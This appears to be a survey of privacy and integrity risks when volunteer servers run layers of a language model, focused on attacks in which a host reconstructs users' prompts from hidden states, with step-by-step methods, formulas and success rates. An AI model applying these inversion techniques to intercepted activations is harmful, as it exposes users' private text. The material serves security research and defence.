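# Privacy and integrity when volunteer servers run the layers of a language model

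## How does a model run on strangers' computers, and whom must the client trust?

Volunteer inference runs a large language model on computers that belong to many different people. Each volunteer's machine holds a few of the model's layers, and a request travels over the internet from machine to machine until it has passed through every layer. *PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known system of this kind, Petals, which came out of the open research collaboration BigScience. Petals works with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

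Volunteer servers let people use models far too large for their own hardware, but these strangers' computers receive the user's text in numerical form and compute the answer. A volunteer may therefore be able to work out what the user wrote (a failure of privacy), change what the user gets back (a failure of integrity), or do both.

### From text to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table assigns every token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of Transformer layers, or blocks. Within a block, attention mixes information from earlier positions in the text into each position's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector on its own. The vector for one position between two blocks is called a hidden state or, in many papers, an activation.

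Write $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, $E$ for the embedding table and $B_l$ for block number $l$. Then

$h_t^0 = E[x_t]$ and $h_t^l = B_l(h_1^{l-1}, \ldots, h_t^{l-1})$.

A hidden state at position $t$ therefore depends only on token $t$ and the tokens before it. After the last block, a final matrix, the output head, converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

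Reprocessing the whole text for each new token would be wasteful. In every block, attention computes two vectors, a key and a value, for each position, and later positions use them. Later tokens cannot change earlier hidden states, so the keys and values stay valid and the machine running the block can keep them in a store called the key-value cache.

### One request through Petals

Suppose a user wants BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters that BigScience released in 2022, to continue a paragraph. The user's computer is the client. The volunteers' computers are the hosts, and each holds as many consecutive blocks of the model as its graphics memory allows. Hosts announce their blocks in a distributed hash table, a directory that the participants maintain without a central server. Before the session starts, the client pings nearby hosts and searches for the fastest chain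 of hosts that covers every block.

The client stores the embedding table locally. For BLOOM, the table has 3.6 billion parameters and takes up most of the 12 GB of memory a client needs. The client looks up a vector for each token of the prompt and sends the vectors to the first host, which runs its blocks on them. The resulting hidden states go to the second host, and so on down the chain. Petals compresses the hidden states before each transfer, which halves the traffic. When the client receives the last block's output, it applies the output head, chooses the next token, looks up that token's embedding and sends that one vector through the same chain.

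No host receives the tokens themselves, but the data passing through the chain represents the reply as well as the prompt, because each token the client chooses becomes the next input.

Descriptions of Petals differ on how much the client computes. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025), the client also runs a few of the model's blocks. In Borzunov and colleagues' description, the hosts run all the blocks, so the first host receives plain embeddings. That host can easily recover the client's text by looking up each vector in the public embedding table, allowing for the small error that compression adds.

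The first trip through the chain differs from the later ones. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a newer system of the same type, uses the usual names for the two phases, prefill and decoding. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, fills the key-value cache and produces the first output token. In decoding, it processes one new token per pass and reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from the cache. A host thus receives the hidden states for every position of the prompt at once, then one more for each token of the reply. Prefill keeps the processor busy, while decoding mostly waits on memory and, when the hosts are far apart, on the network, because each token must pass through the whole chain.

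Volunteers switch their machines off without notice, so the client also stores everything it has sent to each host. If a host disappears, the client finds a replacement and sends it all the earlier inputs so that it can rebuild the missing cache. This has a drawback for privacy, because a host that joins halfway through a conversation receives the hidden states from the beginning.

### Why anyone accepts this

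BLOOM's parameters fill 352 GB in the usual 16-bit format. Holding them takes 44 machines with 8 GB of graphics memory each, or 22 in the 8-bit format that Petals uses. In 2022, a user with one good graphics card could instead use offloading, which keeps the parameters in ordinary memory and copies them to the card as needed. This was slow because every new token required copying the entire model, which takes at least 5.5 seconds for BLOOM.

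Borzunov and colleagues tested Petals on 14 real servers, some personal and some in university labs, across Europe and North America. With a sequence of 128 tokens, the swarm ran at 0.83 steps per second, or one token every 1.2 seconds. Offloading could reach 0.18 steps per second at best. They describe offloading as about an order of magnitude slower, but the real-world swarm was less than five times as fast. This comparison favors offloading, because its figure is a calculated ceiling that assumes perfect hardware and no delays, while the Petals figure was measured. The swarm's advantage is large only in interactive use. With batches of 64 sequences in parallel, it processed 179.4 tokens per second, and offloading on one card could reach 170.3.

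Network delay slows the model more than limited bandwidth does. On 12 simulated servers, raising the round-trip delay from under 5 to 100 milliseconds cut the speed from 1.24 to 0.57 steps per second, whereas reducing the connection from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s did not change the speed. Delay remains the obstacle in 2026, and it limits how many defences a system can use, since any defence that adds a round trip for each token slows the whole reply.

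Commercial services were faster, but users paid for them and could not inspect the model's internal states. Yandex Research's *Petals* (2023), an account by the developers for a general audience, adds that a provider may withdraw a model, which makes research on it hard to reproduce. Petals exposes the hidden states to the client by design, which lets researchers study them or insert small trained modules between blocks but also makes the system hard to keep private.

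### What is running in late 2026

Petals looks dormant. Its latest release, version 2.2.0, dates from 6 September 2023, according to RepositoryStats' *bigscience-workshop / petals* (2025). Another site that tracks software projects, SourcePulse, lists the last code change as two years ago and shows no recent activity in *petals by bigscience-workshop*. The Petals package page still gives instructions for connecting to the public swarm, but it is unclear how many hosts answer, if any, so the 2022 speeds are not a reliable basis for planning.

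Parallax, the system that Tong and colleagues describe, runs a model on a cluster that can span distant locations, but whoever sets up the cluster decides which machines belong to it. It places blocks more cleverly than Petals does, and its developers tested it on real volunteer machines. However, the company behind it, Gradient (2025), released it in November 2025 for people's "own devices and networks", with verification features still to come. The project's page at GradientHQ likewise describes a tool for building one's own cluster. Development also appears to have slowed, as the last change recorded in pt-edge (2026), a catalogue of software repositories, was on 12 March 2026.

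Two younger projects do run public networks that strangers can join. Mesh LLM, which McKelvey (2026) presented in July, divides a model by ranges of layers and passes activations between machines, much as Petals does. It splits a model only if the model doesn't fit on one machine, and it excludes machines with a delay above 80 milliseconds from the split. When a single peer runs the whole model, the client forwards the request itself, so that peer receives the prompt as ordinary text and doesn't have to reconstruct it from activations.

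The other project is SwarmLLM, which its developers call alpha software. A fresh installation joins the public swarm automatically. In September 2026, the developers reported serving a 14-billion-parameter model, much smaller than BLOOM, across three machines on two continents. By default, the client computes the embeddings locally, but the last host encrypts the output for the client and so has access to the unencrypted output. An optional mode keeps the first and last parts of the model on the client, which adds roughly one round trip per token.

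Volunteer inference in late 2026 is therefore a small, experimental field. Most research on attacks and defences concerns Petals or similar designs, and the results apply to newer systems wherever a client sends hidden states to a machine it does not control.

### Whom the client must trust

The mildest adversary is an honest-but-curious host, which runs its blocks correctly while its operator studies the data passing through. The operator needs only a copy of the incoming hidden states, and the client cannot detect the copying because the output is still correct.

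A malicious host may also return wrong results. Borzunov and colleagues name two motives for this, which are to influence other people's outputs and, in a system that pays for work, to collect the reward without doing the calculation. The second seems more likely in practice because it requires no interest in the victim. A broken graphics card or a faulty program can also produce wrong hidden states. Whatever the cause, the client cannot easily check the hidden states it receives.

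The client faces a greater risk when one owner runs several hosts. The owner can combine the data those hosts receive at different points in the chain. The owner can also have them return the same false result, which defeats any check that sends two of them the same request and compares the replies. Some privacy schemes split the client's data between non-colluding servers, which are assumed not to share what they receive. These schemes don't protect the data if the same owner runs the servers.

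One person can also pose as many volunteers, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. In an open network, an identity is typically a cryptographic key that participants generate themselves for free, so a person with a few machines can appear as dozens of unrelated volunteers and can return under a new name after losing a good reputation. Suppose one attacker controls a tenth of the hosts available for each part of the model, and the client chooses among them at random. The first host then has a 10 percent chance of being hostile, however long the chain. One hostile host anywhere in the chain is enough to alter the output, and the chance of at least one is 27 percent (1 − 0.9³) for a chain of three hosts and about 90 percent for the 22 hosts that BLOOM would need on small graphics cards.

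Real clients choose servers by speed, not at random, so an attacker with fast, well-connected machines will get more than a proportional share of the traffic. In Parallax, every machine publishes its own processing delay to the shared directory, and these figures determine the route. A dishonest operator could presumably attract requests by understating its delays.

Open weights help all of these attackers. A host needs only its own blocks to do its job, but its operator can download the rest of the model, including the embedding table, the earlier blocks and the output head. The operator can then run a guessed text through the same computation and compare the result with the hidden states received from the client. *Hidden No More*, a 2025 paper on this kind of prompt inversion, reports nearly perfect recovery of prompts in this setting. The last host can apply the public output head to its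 own results and see which tokens are most likely to come next. If the parameters were secret, a host would know only its own blocks and would have to learn about the rest by experiment. Open weights also help defenders, because anyone with the parameters and enough hardware can rerun a host's blocks and check its output.

Encrypting the connections protects data on the way between machines, but not from the host, which has to decrypt the hidden states before it can multiply them by the model's parameters. In SwarmLLM, when two machines cannot reach each other directly, a third relays the encrypted traffic without being able to read it, but the machines that run the blocks process the activations in the clear. The developers correctly state that machines in the middle of the chain "never see plaintext output", but those machines do see hidden states, which someone can turn back into text.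 Hiding data from the computer that processes it takes other methods, such as computing on encrypted values or using specialised hardware, which need far more resources.

### What the designers promise

The designers, Borzunov and colleagues, call it an important limitation that the hosts of the first layers can recover the input tokens. They advise people with sensitive data to use only hosts they trust or to set up their own isolated swarm. They mention cryptographic protocols and privacy-preserving hardware as possible remedies, but leave both to future work. The paper also proposes, but does not implement, a deposit that hosts would lose if someone proved their results wrong.

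Four years later, the advice has hardly changed. In the Hacker News discussion of Mesh LLM that tionis (2026) started, a user asked how it handles privacy and whether anything stops malicious participants from poisoning the activations. i386, a Mesh LLM contributor, replied that both are "very tough problems we don't have a good answer for yet" and suggested a private mesh with trusted peers. That is good advice, but a private mesh excludes the strangers' computers that a public network was meant to use.

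Nair and Saini (2026), in *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network*, study a network in which each machine runs a whole model. They assume that machines may crash but never send false information, and they leave privacy out of scope.

The closest thing to a general specification is *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference*, an Internet-Draft by Wang, Li and colleagues from March 2026. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. They lapse after six months at most, and this one expired on 3 September 2026. The draft outlines an architecture without a concrete protocol, and it is not a standard. Its threat model is still useful because it is unusually explicit. In it, participants may fabricate results, give different answers to different peers, skip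 the work or operate under several identities, and no trusted hardware is available to stop them.

To defend against such participants, Wang and colleagues aim to detect wrong results, identify who produced them, penalise misbehaviour, and keep requests moving when machines fail. Confidentiality is not one of their aims, and they do not assume that intermediate activations stay secret without an additional mechanism, which they leave to others. This is a little odd, because their document gives the privacy risks of sending user inputs to central data centres as one reason for decentralising.

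## How does a host that knows the model turn hidden states back into text?

In Petals, the first host has the easiest job of any attacker, because it receives the plain embeddings, $h_t^0 = E[x_t]$, and the embedding table $E$ is public. To read the prompt, the host's operator finds the row of the table nearest to each vector:

$\hat{x}_t = \arg\min_{v} \lVert h_t^0 - E[v] \rVert$

Here $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The operator does not have to run any part of the model. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the lookup takes a graphics card a fraction of a second. Compression in transit shifts each vector slightly, but the nearest row is still the right one if the shift is less than half the distance from that row to its closest neighbour.

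This lookup no longer works after the first block. Attention has mixed information from earlier tokens into each vector, so a word's vector depends on the text before it, and a lookup table would need a row for every possible text up to that point. This may be why Borzunov and colleagues named only the hosts of the first layers as a privacy risk. Later work showed that hosts far down the chain can also recover the text.

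The attacks below assume an honest-but-curious host whose operator has the embedding table and every block before the host's own. If the model is open-weight, the operator can simply download these parameters. Operators who lack some of them need other methods.

### Matching one token at a time

Let $F_l(x_1, \ldots, x_t)$ be the hidden state at position $t$ after block $l$. The operator can compute it for any text and compare the result with the hidden state $h_t^l$ that the host received. A hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the operator can work from left to right instead of trying all $32{,}000^{100}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

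At position 1, the operator runs each of the 32,000 vocabulary entries through the first $l$ blocks as a one-token text and keeps the entry whose hidden state matches $h_1^l$. At position 2, the operator runs every two-token text that begins with the recovered token and compares the second hidden state with $h_2^l$. In general,

$\hat{x}_t = \arg\min_{v} \lVert F_l(\hat{x}_1, \ldots, \hat{x}_{t-1}, v) - h_t^l \rVert$

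Each position takes at most 32,000 trials, so the whole prompt takes at most 3.2 million.

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues made this practical in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025). They also presented the attack at a machine-learning conference as *Hidden No More*. Exact matches are rare because graphics cards add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding, so the operator's hidden states differ slightly from those the chain produced. The attack therefore accepts a candidate as soon as the absolute differences between its hidden states and the chain's add up to less than a threshold. If no candidate qualifies, it takes the closest one. The team tuned the threshold for each layer on 50 prompts of their own, which an attacker could also do.

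The other obstacle was speed, because each trial means running a candidate token through all the earlier blocks. Thomas and colleagues used a language model to rank the vocabulary by how likely each token was to follow the text recovered so far, then tried the most likely tokens first. Because ordinary writing is predictable, they needed about 100 trials per position on average, whereas a random order would need half the vocabulary. At that rate, the 100-token example needs about 10,000 trials. They also reused the cached keys and values of the recovered text. Recovering a 50-token prompt then took about two minutes instead of many hours.

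Thomas and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 web texts from after both target models were trained, each cut to at most 50 tokens. They counted a prompt as recovered only if every token was correct. On Gemma-2-2B-IT, the attack recovered every prompt at all six depths they tried, from block 1 to block 26, the model's last. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it recovered every prompt at the depths tested up to block 16, then 99.9 percent at block 21 and 99.7 percent at block 26. A few trials with prompts of more than 200 tokens went equally well.

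The rare failures came mostly from the shortcut. When a prompt contained a stray line break, a hyphen or an accidentally repeated word, the language model sometimes ranked a wrong token above the right one, and the wrong token's hidden state was close enough to pass the threshold. Searching the full vocabulary and keeping the best match would avoid these errors but take longer. The ranking should also help less with unpredictable text such as a random password, where the right token may be far down the list.

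These two models are much smaller than the ones people need volunteers to run. Each trial takes more computation in a larger model, and a volunteer whose GPU holds only a few blocks has to find a way to run all the earlier ones. However, the volunteer can save the hidden states and recover the text later, on other hardware and with no deadline.

### Narrowing the candidates first

Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, attacked models closer to the size that Petals was built for. They argue that the same exhaustive matching recovers the prompt perfectly, but they call it "intractable" because it runs the model once per vocabulary entry at every position. Their own attack first estimates the input embeddings for the whole prompt at once, which yields a short list of candidates for each position. It then picks from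 that list by matching hidden states.

The first stage ignores, for the moment, that a prompt consists of tokens. It starts from random vectors $z_1, \ldots, z_T$ in place of the embeddings, runs them through the earlier blocks, and adjusts them by gradient descent until the output resembles the observed hidden states. Let $H$ stand for all the observed hidden states together and $F_l(z)$ for the hidden states that the vectors produce. The attack minimises

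$\lVert F_l(z) - H \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_{v} \lVert z_t - E[v] \rVert^2$

The first term measures how far the hidden states produced by the vectors are from the observed ones. Minimising this term alone often leads to inputs that correspond to no real text, because many such inputs give almost the same hidden states as the prompt. The second term penalises each vector for its distance from the nearest real token's embedding, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The attack also keeps every coordinate within the range that occurs in the embedding table.

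In the second stage, the attack goes through the prompt from left to right. At each position, it collects the ten tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the estimated vector and adds the ten to which a smaller model, Llama-7B, assigns the highest probability of coming next. It then runs each candidate through the earlier blocks and keeps the one that produces the hidden state closest to the observed state. The smaller model helps mainly with punctuation and words like "of", which are hard to tell apart by their embeddings alone.

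Qu and colleagues tested their attack on 150 prompts from each of three datasets: airline reviews, medical records and summaries of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. In the main experiment, four participants each ran 20 of the 80 blocks of Llama-65B. The client ran the first 20 and the attacker the last 20, so the attacker received hidden states that had passed through 60 blocks. On the airline reviews, the attack reached a token accuracy of 88.4 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for the best earlier method. That method trains a separate model to generate the text but uses the hidden states only at the start, so its output matches the prompt less closely as the text gets longer.

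Both stages contribute, as a comparison with simpler versions of each on the airline reviews shows:

| First stage | Second stage | Token accuracy | Named entities fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | Nearest embedding | 38.5% | 4.0% |
| With penalty | Nearest embedding | 54.9% | 19.0% |
| Without penalty | Matching hidden states | 65.1% | 26.7% |
| With penalty | Matching hidden states | 88.4% | 66.1% |

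Named entities, such as people and places, matter most for privacy. The two-thirds recovery rate for them is lower than the token accuracy because a name often consists of several tokens, and one wrong token makes the whole name wrong. On the medical records and the court cases, however, the attack recovered over 95 percent of the entities. In one airline review that Qu and colleagues print, the flight number JP650 came out as "pp250", but almost everything after the garbled first sentence was right. The court text they print also has errors in its opening words. Errors are expected there because the smaller model has little text to base its predictions on at the start of a prompt.

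Running more blocks before the attacker sees the hidden states gives the client little protection. With five participants, the attack recovered 93.2 percent of tokens after 16 blocks and 87.5 percent after 64. When the attacker was the last participant, the attack recovered 88.9 percent on OPT-66B and 92.8 percent on Llama-2-70B.

Nearly all of the remaining 12 percent of tokens were missed because the list of candidates was too short, not because the model had destroyed the information. The right token was on the list 89.5 percent of the time, and when it was, matching picked it 99.2 percent of the time. Doubling both halves of the list hardly helped, but Thomas and colleagues' attack continues down the ranking until a token fits, and it almost always found the right one. An operator who combined the two methods would probably do better than 88 percent. Thomas and colleagues' results also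 suggest that "intractable" was too pessimistic.

Qu and colleagues ran all of this in simulation. They informed the developers of Petals and of LocalAI, another project that supports shared inference, 60 days before publication. Petals has had no release since then.

### A simpler attack on newer models

Some systems let the client run the first few blocks so that no host sees plain embeddings. In *What Does the Server See?* (May 2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues use an attack called ActInv to test how much this helps. In their setup, the client runs the first five blocks and a single server runs the rest. For this purpose, the server is in the same position as a volunteer host that receives hidden states after block 5.

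ActInv uses neither the penalty nor the helper model. It starts from random rows of the embedding table and adjusts the vectors for all positions together over 2,000 gradient steps to make the resulting hidden states point in the same direction as the observed ones. It then replaces each vector with the nearest token.

Fan and colleagues tested this on general questions averaging 36 tokens and medical consultations averaging 112. For six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, precision was above 99 percent and recall above 98 percent. The attack worked least well on the smallest Falcon3 model, which has one billion parameters, but recall was still about 92 percent. Five local blocks therefore provide almost no privacy against a host that has the model's parameters.

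These percentages are not directly comparable with token accuracy, because they presumably also count tokens that ActInv recovers but puts in the wrong position. ActInv returns as many tokens as the prompt contains, so precision and recall would be equal if only tokens in the right position counted, but the two differ.

Fan and colleagues also ran Qu and colleagues' attack on Qwen3-8B. Its average of precision and recall was 98.5 percent, and it took 9.6 minutes per prompt, while ActInv scored 99.5 percent and took 7.2 minutes. Qu and colleagues' attack did much better here than on Llama-65B, but the two tests used different models, measures and, most importantly, depths. Fan and colleagues present ActInv as simpler and faster than its rivals, but they did not time it against Thomas and colleagues' attack, which took two minutes for 50 tokens and so looks faster. Elsewhere they estimate that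 ActInv would take 40 seconds on a 100-token prompt, which is hard to reconcile with 7.2 minutes for shorter prompts.

ActInv may not work as well deeper in the chain. On the general questions, recall for the smallest Qwen3 model fell from 98.9 percent after two blocks to 69.8 percent after seven. In that test, the client had also set half of the values in each hidden state to zero, so the figures do not isolate the effect of depth. Fan and colleagues offer no evidence for hosts 20 or 60 blocks in, where the other two attacks are the main concern.

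Fan and colleagues argue that such a crude search succeeds because small errors stay small. The search never reproduces the observed hidden states exactly, so its success depends on how far a small mismatch at a layer's output moves the estimate of its input. They call this the perturbation amplification factor and find it consistently low for activation functions, the nonlinear steps that other researchers had expected to make inversion hard. The explanation is plausible, but their check of it is confusing, because they predict that removing a layer with a high factor should make the attack more successful, which implies a positive correlation, and then report a negative one as confirmation.

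### Why distinct hidden states are not enough

All these attacks depend on different prompts producing different hidden states. If two prompts produced the same ones, no method could tell which the client had sent. A function is injective if it never maps two different inputs to the same output. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under certain assumptions, the mapping from prompts to hidden states essentially always has this property.

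Let $r(s; \theta)$ be the hidden state at the last position of prompt $s$ after the final block of a model with parameters $\theta$. The theorem concerns models like those in this field, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. It assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Every component must be real-analytic, which means very smooth: near any point, a power series describes it exactly. The developers must draw the initial parameters at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and train for a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, the trained parameters $\theta_T$ satisfy

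$s \neq s' \implies r(s; \theta_T) \neq r(s'; \theta_T)$

for all prompts $s$ and $s'$ up to the maximum length.

The proof starts with two different prompts. The squared distance between their hidden states is a real-analytic function of the parameters, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing parameters for which the two hidden states differ. Random initial parameters therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same hidden state. Training does not create such collisions either, because a training step cannot map a region with volume onto a set without any. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the result holds for all of them at once.

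Real models do not meet all the assumptions behind the guarantee. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) notes that it may fail when developers clip gradients or update parameters in low precision, both of which are common. Giving two tokens the same embedding can also force a collision. In practice, though, collisions do not seem to occur. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in six models and found no matches. They conclude that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states is handling the user's text and should have the data-protection duties that come with it. If regulators agreed, every volunteer who runs a host would have those duties.

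However, the theorem guarantees only that one prompt fits, and gives no way to find it among $32{,}000^{100}$ possibilities. In principle, the final hidden state alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that state to future work. Inversion takes a host little computation because the host receives the hidden state of every position, and each one depends only on the text up to that point. The host can therefore run a small search at each position instead of one enormous search over whole prompts.

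Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, relies on the same two facts. Like Thomas and colleagues' attack, it recovers one token at a time and needs at most $T \times |V|$ trials for $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|V|$. It chooses the next candidate using gradients instead of a language model's predictions. On GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error in 28 seconds each on average, while trying tokens in random order took over an hour. Ten of those prompts were random strings of tokens, so SipIt does not need predictable text. It is slower on larger models. Recovering ten tokens from Llama-3.1-8B, with its parameters rounded to 4 bits, took about nine minutes, even though SipIt tried only 0.2 percent of the vocabulary at each position.

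A different search can be much slower and less accurate with the same information. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also attacked the smallest GPT-2, using hidden states from its last layer. They optimise a vector freely at each position and convert it to a token only at the end, whereas SipIt tests a real token at every step. Their standard version recovered 66.9 percent of ten-token prompts without error. Doubling the number of steps and testing up to 10,000 nearby tokens per position instead of 2,000 raised this to 97.5 percent. On 100 prompts used to compare the methods, SipIt recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the two versions of the other method took 17.8 and 30.6 seconds. Most of the other method's failures involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together, so it usually still recovered the text an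 attacker cares about.

Słowikowski and Majewski's method lets an attacker find where a reconstruction went wrong without having seen the original prompt. After choosing a token, the attacker can run it through the model and measure how far its hidden state is from the observed one. The difference is practically zero as long as every token is right, but it jumps at the first wrong token. By the end of the prompt, the accumulated difference is about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a correct recovery. Rounding differences between machines would make this gap smaller, but Thomas and colleagues' thresholds show that it would still be large enough to use.

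The theorem also applies only to real token sequences. The first stage of Qu and colleagues' attack and the whole of ActInv search among arbitrary vectors, where different inputs can produce the same or nearly the same hidden states. Fan and colleagues write that ActInv inherits the theorem's guarantee of exact recovery, but this does not follow, because an optimiser can closely match the observed hidden states with vectors that are not the embeddings of any text. Qu and colleagues introduced their penalty to solve this problem. The evidence for ActInv's success after five blocks is therefore only experimental.

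The theorem also doesn't make inversion robust to noise, because two distinct hidden states can be extremely close. Nikolaou and colleagues give a condition under which SipIt tolerates noise. Each possible next token, appended to the text recovered so far, produces a hidden state, and $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between any two of these states. If the noise in the observed hidden state is smaller than $\Delta/2$, the right token is still the closest match. With more noise, a wrong token can be closer, and the attack may continue from a wrong prefix.

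The theorem guarantees only that $\Delta$ is above zero. In the test with 100,000 prompts, the closest pair of hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. Hidden states also grow as they pass through the model, so the larger gap does not mean that deep layers tolerate more noise. When von Strauss corrected for this growth in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, the separation stayed roughly constant from layer to layer, though it shrank with longer prompts and coarser rounding. On the prompts von Strauss sampled, rounding the hidden states to 8 bits produced no collisions, while rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in the deeper layers. The compression in Petals is comparable to the 8-bit rounding, since it halves the size of 16-bit values.

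## What can a host learn when it knows less, and what does it see besides the prompt?

The attacks described so far need the parameters of every block before the host's own. A client can keep some of these secret by using an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts a public model to one person's task or style. In LoRA, the most common kind, training leaves each parameter matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction to it:

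$W' = W + BA$

If $W$ has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains 67 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so the correction contains about 262,000 numbers.

Qu and colleagues consider a client who sends each host only the corrections for that host's blocks. The host's operator knows the public model but only one part of the adapter, so running a guessed text through the earlier blocks no longer exactly reproduces the observed hidden states, even if the guess is right.

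The attack therefore estimates the adapter as well. It alternates between improving its estimate of the prompt and adjusting the missing corrections so that the earlier blocks reproduce the observed hidden states more closely. It recovered 85.4 percent of tokens on Guanaco-65B, a fine-tuned version of Llama, compared with 88.4 percent on Llama-65B with all parameters known, so the secret adapter gave the client very little protection. It would give even less if one person ran several hosts, because that person could combine the parts of the adapter held by each host.

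### Attacks that use the network itself

In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao assume that the operator knows none of the other hosts' parameters. But the operator can also join the network as a client, send their own text through the chain and record the hidden states that arrive at their host. The operator already knows the token that corresponds to each hidden state, so they can train a classifier on these pairs. The same method would help an operator who could download the model but lacks the hardware to run the earlier blocks, because other volunteers run them.

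The classifier predicts each token from its hidden state alone. This works because, in practice, a hidden state depends mostly on the token at its own position, though it also depends on all the earlier tokens. Luo and colleagues compared "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence about a cat. After the first block, the hidden states differed strongly at the changed word and only slightly at the words after it. Hidden states for the same token therefore form clusters, whatever text comes before them.

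Luo and colleagues built three versions of the attack. In the similar-text version, the attacker can make unlimited queries and has a collection of text like the client's. About 200 examples of each token were enough to train a good classifier.

In the different-text version, the attacker can send unlimited queries but only has text of a different kind from the prompts it wants to recover. A classifier trained on Wikipedia recovered 98 percent of tokens from other Wikipedia text at a late layer of GPT-2, but only 61 percent from a set of questions, because about a quarter of the tokens in the questions never occurred in the classifier's training text. To get examples of these missing tokens, the attacker appends each one to 256 random stretches of text and sends the results through the chain.

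The no-text version has no text collection and a small query budget. It sends every vocabulary entry through the chain at least once, in random order, and compares the client's hidden states with the results. It accepts only confident matches at first, adds them to its examples and trains a classifier on the enlarged set. For each remaining gap, a language model picks whichever of the five most likely tokens best fits the surrounding text.

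The token accuracies for GPT-2, which has 36 blocks in the version tested, show how much the depth matters:

| Version | Queries | After block 1 | After block 19 | After block 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar text | Unlimited | 99.7% | 99.1% | 94.1% |
| Different text | Unlimited | 92.6% | 91.4% | 83.9% |
| No text | 8 per vocabulary entry | 99.3% | 70.1% | 20.3% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the different-text version was tested on prompts full of names and dates, while the other two were tested on Wikipedia text. That probably explains why it trails the no-text version after block 1. But accuracy does decline with depth, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the clusters spreading and overlapping in later layers. They summarize the first two versions as more than 90 percent accurate, but the different-text version fell to about 81 percent at the end of both Phi-3.5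 and Llama-3.2.

Even a poor reconstruction can reveal what a prompt is about. One of the test questions asked when the word "Slavs" was used in the national anthem of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. The no-text version, using the last layer of GPT-2 and 16 queries per vocabulary entry, produced a largely nonsensical sentence that still contained "Slavs", "national anthem" and "Yugoslavia". The no-text version's token accuracy at that layer was about 42 percent.

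The number of query tokens needed varies widely between versions. For Phi-3.5, whose vocabulary has 32,064 entries, the similar-text version needed 2.4 million tokens and the different-text version 73 million. At the 179 tokens per second that Petals reached with large batches in 2022, the first would take under four hours and the second nearly five days. Larger vocabularies would take longer. The no-text version can run on as few as 32,064 tokens, which would hardly stand out among a busy client's requests.

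Luo and colleagues ran these tests on a local Petals installation, with models of at most 3.8 billion parameters. They saw similar clusters in Llama-3.1-70B and expect the attacks to work on it, but did not try them. If the attacks do work, an operator could read everyone's requests as they arrive instead of choosing a few to reconstruct later. The searches that Thomas, Qu and others use take minutes for each prompt, while a trained classifier needs only one pass through a small network for each token.

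### With the weights and without them

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) compares attackers who have the model's parameters with attackers who can only collect hidden states. Most of its results are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which combine the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of the prompt's tokens that are recovered.

In their best-known result, they recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an F1 of 86.88. The attack, Token Basis Selection, needs the model's parameters. Like Qu and colleagues' first stage, it searches for input embeddings that reproduce the observed hidden states. An unrestricted search failed in the deeper layers because the gradients reached magnitudes around $10^{12}$. Token Basis Selection keeps the gradients manageable by building each embedding from a fixed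 set of basis vectors, derived from the embedding table, and limiting how large the embedding can get. It then replaces each embedding with the nearest token.

That last step loses some accuracy. In one mental-health prompt, the attack returned "boyfriend" where the client had written "friend", because "friend" was only the third-nearest token. An attacker who ran the nearest few candidates through the earlier blocks and compared the hidden states, as Thomas and colleagues do, would probably have found the right word. Dong and colleagues did not recover any of their longest prompts exactly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but this reflects the limits of their method more than a lack of information in the hidden states.

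Two approaches were tested for an attacker without the parameters. The first applies when the secret model is a modified version of a public one. The attacker works out which public model it came from, trains a copy of that model to produce similar hidden states, and runs Token Basis Selection on the copy. This worked badly. On mental-health prompts, F1 was 43 for a medical model derived from Llama-3 and 31 for Llama-3.1. On coding prompts, the scores were 30 and 17.

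Qu and colleagues' attack succeeds even when the adapter is secret, which seems to conflict with these scores. One likely reason is that their attack fits its estimate of the adapter to the hidden states it is trying to invert, whereas Dong and colleagues train the copy on unrelated text. Qu and colleagues also test candidate tokens against the hidden states, which corrects many small errors. Dong and colleagues' scores therefore probably overstate how much keeping a fine-tuned model secret protects its users.

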